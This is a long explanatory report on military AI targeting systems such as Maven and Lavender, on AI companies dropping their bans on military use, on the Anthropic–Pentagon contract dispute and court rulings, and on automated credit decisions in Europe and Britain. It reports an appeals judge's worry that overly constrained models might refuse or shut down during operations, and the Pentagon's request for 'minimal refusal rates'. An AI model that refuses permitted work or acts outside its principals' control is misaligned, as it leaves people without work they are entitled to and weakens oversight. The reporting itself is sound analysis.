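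By March 2026 every US combatant command, which directs operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the budget. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to give more users access, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes how the system has spread into logistics, supply chains and budgeting.

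Feinberg wrote in the memo that the new status would also allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). This suggests that formal standards were still to come for a system that US forces were already using widely in a war, though it doesn't prove that earlier testing was poor.

Maven reached this position without going through the senior review. The directive covers weapon systems, and the department treats the drone or missile as the weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this reading overlooks the software where the decision now happens. They say software that gathers intelligence, assigns targets and determines when to strike can "select and engage" as the directive uses the phrase, and they expect it soon to do so without an operator in the loop. They want the definition to cover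 any such software, but they don't call for a ban. They also urge the United States to experiment with autonomy faster because its rivals are learning from combat.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account of soldiers approving AI-generated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported it for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

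Abraham's first article, in November 2023, described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had already boasted that the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, half of which the army attacked. He said intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year.

Lavender, a system described in an April 2024 article, marks people as suspected militants. Six officers told Abraham that it rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The army approved wide use of its lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to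 confirm that the person was a man.

If the sample was representative, a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list, or 3,700, were marked by mistake. On this account, human approval was close to a formality. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and checking that the person was male would catch a mistake only if the software had marked a woman.

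The Israeli military disputed the officers' accounts. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful under international law. Nobody outside the military can settle the dispute, because the records are secret. Still, the six officers' accounts were broadly consistent, and a written rule that each target must be verified does not rule out officers spending 20 seconds on each one.

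According to the officers, the army had also loosened its rule on attacking named individuals in their homes. Before the war, it had allowed these attacks only against senior commanders, after lengthy checks. Once it allowed them against all militants, even the most junior, it needed far more names than analysts could research by hand.

### Ukraine and the last stretch of flight

In Ukraine, radio jamming pushed developers to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to Bondar and Mande, and most of them depend on a constant link to a pilot. Jamming can break that link and is often worst near the target. In the automated systems, the pilot picks a target on the screen, then software locks on and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. In an earlier CSIS report, from 2025, Bondar estimated that this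 kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

Under the US definitions such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. A drone that went a step further and looked for a new target after losing contact with its operator would be autonomous. A sentence in the 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to prevent this. The 2023 edition does not include that sentence, although a weapon with any mode meant to select its own targets still counts as autonomous.

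It is unclear whether either side has taken that step at scale. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded drones that handle a whole mission alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". They describe narrower uses as routine in Ukraine, namely automatic target recognition and help with navigation.

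### The Iran war

US forces used Maven widely in the 2026 war with Iran. By then the system included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, a company in dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds, but it isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on each, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared many of them before the war.

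Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Old data caused mistaken strikes long before AI, and the reports do not establish that the software chose the school. But a person who checks a target against the same records the software used will repeat the error. To catch it, they need a second source, such as a recent photograph, and time to look at it.

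### How advice becomes a decision

As these systems propose targets faster, officers have less time to review each one. If a targeting cell of ten officers must approve every strike, and each works eight hours a day, they have 4,800 minutes a day between them. With 50 proposed targets a day, they can spend 96 minutes on each, enough to read the intelligence and question whoever supplied it. If software raises the number to 1,000, they have less than five minutes for each. At 10,000, they have 29 seconds, about what the Israeli officer described.

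The approval rule is the same on all three days. Nobody has authorised the software to decide, and it may be no better or worse than before. But by the third day the officers can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one, so the software's choice is effectively final. They could refuse to approve targets they cannot check, but most of the targets would then go unused, and their commanders bought the software so that those targets could be used.

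More officers would restore the time, but armies adopt targeting software partly to need fewer officers, as the comparison between 20 people and 2,000 shows. Better software would leave fewer errors to catch. The US government argued in another 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That is plausible for guidance in the last seconds of flight. It is harder to defend using software to choose whom to attack on those grounds, because accurate guidance doesn't help if the software has picked the wrong person.

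It is hard to tell whether the safeguard has eroded in the American case. The directive is meant to prevent unintended attacks, and judging whether it does requires knowing how often the software proposes a wrong target and how often reviewers catch the error. The Pentagon has published neither figure for Maven. Reviewers may be catching the errors, but outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon has expanded the system anyway, citing faster decisions and better links between sensors and weapons. In the Israeli case, if the officers' figures are correct, the safeguard eroded even though the duty to verify targets remained.

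### The talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, so there was no international ban to erode. Diplomats have tried to create one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets governments add protocols on particular weapons, such as the one banning blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, began talks in 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts in 2017. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a proposal.

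About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for the weapons to be banned before they spread, according to the Congressional Research Service. They doubt that a machine can tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain, as the law of war requires, and they ask who would answer for its mistakes. A larger group wants binding rules, though not necessarily a full ban. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The legal news service JURIST reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

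The United States opposes a ban and prefers voluntary norms. In 2023 it launched a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already governs these weapons. It also wants any talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law of war was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

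On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. This means the group can draft text, but nobody is committed to negotiating a treaty, and governments will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. Switzerland's ambassador, who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". A mandate to draft is some progress after more than a decade of talks, but the consensus rule will still apply to the finished draft. A treaty limited to weapons that select targets without a person also might not cover software such as Maven, where a person still approves the targets.

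### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is meanwhile building an organisation around such weapons. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon asked for roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

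The command's name implies more autonomy than its approved mission requires. That mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and humans could still pilot many of them. But jamming and the shortage of pilots push large drone fleets towards autonomy, as they have in Ukraine.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach its first working capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, and the Senate committee's June draft had already proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems. If legislation doesn't arrive, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according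 to the memo.

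## Why did AI companies give up their bans on military use?

US forces could run Claude inside Maven because Anthropic had agreed to supply the model. A few years earlier, several leading AI companies had voluntary rules against some or all military work. OpenAI removed its ban in January 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban that November, and Google deleted its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

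### Google's list

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, days after telling staff that it would not renew its Maven contract. A section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" listed weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its whole list of banned AI uses. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". This is a reason to supply democratic governments, but it doesn't address whether AI weapons had become safer since 2018.

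The April 2026 agreement, which allows classified work for "any lawful government purpose", completed the change. In eight years Google had gone from a clear ban on weapons work to a standard that required judgment, and then to whatever the law allows. Google still turns down some work, and it withdrew from a drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. But no published rule required that decision, so outsiders can't predict what Google will refuse next.

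### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* revealed that a rewrite had dropped "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and still forbade them to "develop or use weapons".

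OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted its ban on military use. It said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer, then added that it wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

The new wording no longer excluded armies as customers and banned only some of what they might do, so an army could now use ChatGPT to write code or process orders. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to support warfighting systems while claiming no part in weapons, because command systems are part of how a weapon works. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on risks including military use, said the new policy emphasised compliance with the law over safety.

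OpenAI had cited the high risk of physical harm as the reason for its ban, and it dropped the ban without offering evidence that the risk had fallen. Two months earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said that most available AI tools were not "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's own ethical principles. For work that feeds into combat, dropping the ban therefore eroded a safety limit. But the ban also covered paperwork, and a company doesn't need much evidence to let soldiers use a chatbot for that.

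OpenAI's ban may have restricted little in practice. Wired reported in March 2026 that, while the ban was in place, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, a major defence contractor that resells OpenAI's technology. A ban in one company's terms of use does little if customers can get the same model from a partner with different terms. OpenAI also declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the military.

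### Meta's exception

Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited "military" and "warfare" uses. In November 2024 Meta kept the ban but exempted US government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. It argued publicly, much as Google later did, that the United States and its allies should stay ahead in AI.

Meta's ban had been hard to enforce because the company cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. Days before Meta changed the rule, the press reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model. The ban had therefore restrained American agencies that respected licences more than it restrained anyone else. This is a fair argument against the ban, but it does not show that military use had become safe.

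### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The announcement gave few details about the work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

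Many pages of the four contracts are heavily redacted, but they show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts also provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information. By the summer of 2025, all four companies had accepted military work in general. The remaining dispute was over whether a supplier could still exclude particular uses.

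### OpenAI's classified contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached a further agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, covering the use of its AI on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name for itself, lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The company also published the clauses meant to protect these red lines.

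| Subject | Limit in the contract | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Use in general | The Pentagon must follow the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols | It may use the system for "all lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them | Only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system will not take them over | Only where the same rules require a person's approval |
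| AI in weapon systems | Rigorous testing before deployment | Cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023 |
| Americans' private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" | "As consistent with" existing surveillance law |
| Domestic law enforcement | No use | Except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other law |

OpenAI's red line on weapons is absolute, but the contract clause that implements it applies only where another rule requires human control. Suppose the Pentagon wanted the model to choose targets for a group of drones and order the attacks with nobody involved. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, which a commander can exercise by deciding to launch. Unless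 some other rule requires human control, the clause would not forbid this. The testing requirement would still apply, but the directive already imposes it.

The clause would mean more if Congress passed a law requiring human control. Until then, what it requires depends mostly on policies the Pentagon writes for itself.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This seems to go beyond a promise to obey the law. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the ban covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information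 about Americans that analysts pick up while looking for something else.

### Do OpenAI's safeguards make up for the wording?

OpenAI argues that the wording is only one layer of protection. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company says that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on "edge devices", such as a drone's own computer. It also keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes programs called classifiers that check whether someone is crossing a red line. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved, and OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

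The cloud argument works well for a drone that must keep fighting after jamming cuts its link, because that drone has to carry its software on board. It is weaker for a weapon that stays connected, and it fails for the kind of targeting that Maven supports, because software can draw up a list of targets in a data centre.

OpenAI's control of its own safeguards is a better argument. Anthropic relied on contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, whereas OpenAI says it can check for violations itself. But a use could cross OpenAI's red line and still be lawful, and therefore allowed by the contract. OpenAI could presumably block it, since the company says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the Pentagon could reply that it had paid for all lawful uses.

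The Pentagon has at least asked for a model that refuses fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a contract document released to The Intercept called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't include it. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The public record doesn't show whether the signed contract includes the phrase.

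OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text supports this most clearly for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. That could matter because Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. But the weapons clause refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. And even if the contract locks in the 2023 directive, that directive never required a person to approve each attack.

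### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had also relaxed its rules for military customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout, and the Pentagon accepted those limits for years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company received only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

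In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows things that existing law "was not written to address".

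Tests could resolve the first concern by showing that the model was reliable in realistic combat conditions, and Congress could address the second by updating surveillance law. Neither had happened, so dropping the limits at that point would have been erosion. The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

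### The ultimatum

Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract must allow "any lawful use". At the February meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

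Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its classified agreement the same day. It said it opposed the designation and had asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms.

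The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict the department more than the law does, had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the approval role referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had said the Pentagon could call it for permission to exceed one of its limits. A military would understandably reject an arrangement that might involve phoning a company during a crisis, though Anthropic seems to have meant the offer as a concession.

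Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

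On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The announcement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". Warren asked for the full terms and asked whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. By September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

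### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The 2010 law before her concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a military system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do this. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see how people use it. Any new version goes through security testing and independent evaluation first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

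Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The case before it concerned a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition requires no bad motive. Anthropic might be unable to alter a model in use, but it shapes the next one through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering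 prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but the two rulings conflict over motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, while the majority in Washington held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

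A military needs to know how its software will behave, and testing may not reveal every change in a new model, whichever AI company made it. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic differed from other AI companies because it had refused the Pentagon's terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

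Her warning matters for OpenAI, whose case for the classified contract depends on running and updating its own safeguards while the military uses the model. That is more control than Anthropic had over Claude. If a supplier's power to restrict a model is a security risk, the Pentagon could one day make the same argument against OpenAI.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that day that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation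 under the 2018 law remains in force.

### Should the supplier or the government decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump said those decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A commander who depends on a tool also needs to know that its maker won't withdraw or restrict it over a policy disagreement. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made this argument after Lin's ruling. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

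Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, and not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. So both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere and that Anthropic could decline to sell, though their public statements suggest less agreement. They disagreed about whether a company could sell with conditions and whether the government could punish it for insisting on them.

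The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had decided what the military may do with AI. On autonomous weapons, it has mostly left the question to the Pentagon, so "all lawful uses" often means all uses that the Pentagon's own rules allow. Letting a chief executive set the limits is not very democratic either, and another company could choose worse limits than Anthropic's. But a supplier's refusal at least leaves the government free to buy from another company or ask Congress for a law. A penalty that extends to the supplier's other customers makes refusal much harder, even for companies that know about a real defect in their product.

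### Why staff lost their leverage

Google's staff got the company to leave Project Maven in 2018, but their 2026 letter did not keep it out of classified work. Alex Turner, who took part in the internal opposition, has described how that opposition failed. His account is one participant's view, but the outcome is not disputed.

Staff at rival companies also supported Anthropic, though they could not change what their employers had signed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in Washington in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In San Francisco, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks openly.

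One likely reason for the difference is that Google risked little more than a contract when it gave in to its staff in 2018. By 2026, several rivals were ready to take Google's place, and companies had seen what might happen to one that refused the Pentagon's terms.

### What refusal cost

The July 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each over two years. But Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors and other customers might leave too. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-weapons work with the Food and Drug Administration.

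These figures are Anthropic's own, and Lin's injunction in March limited the damage. Even so, the threatened loss was many times the value of the contract. That helps explain why a company might accept the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but not why OpenAI, Meta and Google dropped their bans earlier, before anyone had made such a threat. Those companies wanted government work or wanted the United States and its allies to lead in AI, probably both.

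Competition also limited what Anthropic could achieve by holding out. Its refusal kept the two limits on Claude, but the Pentagon could still seek the same uses from other companies. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and nine weeks later it announced eight vendors.

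## How did automated credit decisions become normal?

Most limits on military AI were promises that companies could withdraw, but legislatures set the limits on lending, starting in the 1970s. In 1978, France banned decisions made solely by automated profiling. The United States accepted credit scoring in the same decade, as long as it was statistically sound and lenders told refused applicants why. Software can now refuse a loan in both Europe and the United States without anyone looking at the application.

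A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to repay. A credit agency or lender calculates it from records such as missed payments, current debts and how long the person has been borrowing.

### France's ban and its exceptions

The 1978 French data law barred courts from judging human behaviour even partly on the basis of automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality, according to the text adopted by the Sénat, France's upper house. Administrative and private decisions that judged behaviour could be based partly, but not solely, on such a profile. A bank could therefore use a credit score if it also considered something else. The law also let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

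Its purpose, set out in the first article as the Sénat passed it, is that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. These requirements do not depend on how accurately a machine predicts.

The French government later wrote in a bill that France had "largely contributed to inspiring" the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness. In its drafts, the European Commission had argued that people would otherwise lose the ability to influence decisions about themselves, and that officials might trust a computer's apparently objective result so much that they gave up their own responsibility.

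The directive also introduced exceptions, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) changed when it replaced the directive. The current exceptions are in the European Union's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*.

| Law | What it restricts | When it allows a solely automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Administrative and private decisions that judge behaviour | The article has no exceptions |
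| EU directive, 1995 | Significant decisions that evaluate a person | For a contract, if the person got what they asked for or had safeguards such as a chance to give their view; or under a law with safeguards |
| GDPR, 2016 | All decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | If necessary for a contract; under a law with safeguards; or with explicit consent |

The GDPR loosened the rule by adding an exception for consent, but it tightened other parts. The rule now also covers decisions that don't evaluate anyone's personality. Under the contract exception, an automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract, whereas the directive required only that it be part of making or performing one. Someone refused credit under the contract or consent exception can also demand that a person intervene.

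In 2018, forty years after the original ban, France changed its law to match the GDPR, after which a French bank could lawfully refuse a loan by software alone. *Amendement n° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) added the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions to the French rule, and a Senate committee adopted it. Another amendment, in the Assemblée nationale, set out an exception for individual administrative decisions that follow transparency rules and do not use sensitive data.

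All these laws apply only to decisions made "solely" by machine, so a lender can avoid them by adding a person. A French minister told the Assemblée nationale that human intervention must be real and not just formal. But to enforce that, a regulator has to find out what the person does with each file.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Lenders had another way around the rule, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplies scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the banks made the decisions.

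The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The dispute was over whether producing a score could be a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough.

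The court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include calculating a score, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*. The ruling applies when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to set up, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. In the German case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

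The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have rights against the bank, which might not know how the score worked, but would not have the same rights against the agency, which did know.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses everyone who scores below 600. The credit agency's software scores 3,000 applicants below 600, and an employee opens each of their files and clicks "refuse". Loan officers read the other 7,000 files, check income and rent, and refuse 1,400.

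For the 3,000, the score determines the outcome despite the employee's click, so the agency's calculation is itself a decision under Article 22 and needs one of the three exceptions. For the 7,000, the officers also rely on income and rent, so the calculation probably isn't such a decision, even for the 1,400 they refuse.

Now suppose the employee reads payslips and approves some of the 3,000. If 900 get loans, a low score no longer leads to refusal in almost all cases, and the lender can say that a person decides. If only 30 do, the refusal rate is still 99 per cent and the ruling very likely applies. The court did not say where between those figures the line falls.

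The ruling did not ban scoring. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether a German exemption permits credit scoring based solely on an automated decision. But agencies can no longer assume that the rules on automated decisions apply only to their customers.

A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned a customer's right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

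### Britain reverses the rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EduVerse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D replace Article 22 in British law. A company can now make most significant decisions solely by machine on almost any legal ground for processing the data. The old kind of restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

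Companies must still tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should stop lenders from relying on an employee who approves results without reviewing them. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

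This changes lending less than it seems to, because British lenders could already automate decisions under the contract exception. The bigger difference is that a lender no longer has to show that an automated decision falls within an exception. It may automate by default, and applicants have to ask if they want a person involved.

### The Commission's attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something similar for the EU in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, called this a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions.

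The Commission also wanted to settle what "necessary" means. On a strict reading, if a small lender's staff have time to read every application, automated refusals aren't necessary for its loan contracts, because a person could make the decisions. Under the proposal, the lender could automate them anyway, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". This would make the contract exception available to nearly every lender.

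The EU's data protection authorities objected to the changes, which they said needed clarifying to be "meaningful and legally sound" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They wanted to keep the ban in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

Member states then undid much of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that their first compromise appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. The draft of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. But it keeps the looser idea of necessity in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does. Under this recital, a lender may automate a decision even if a human could make it.

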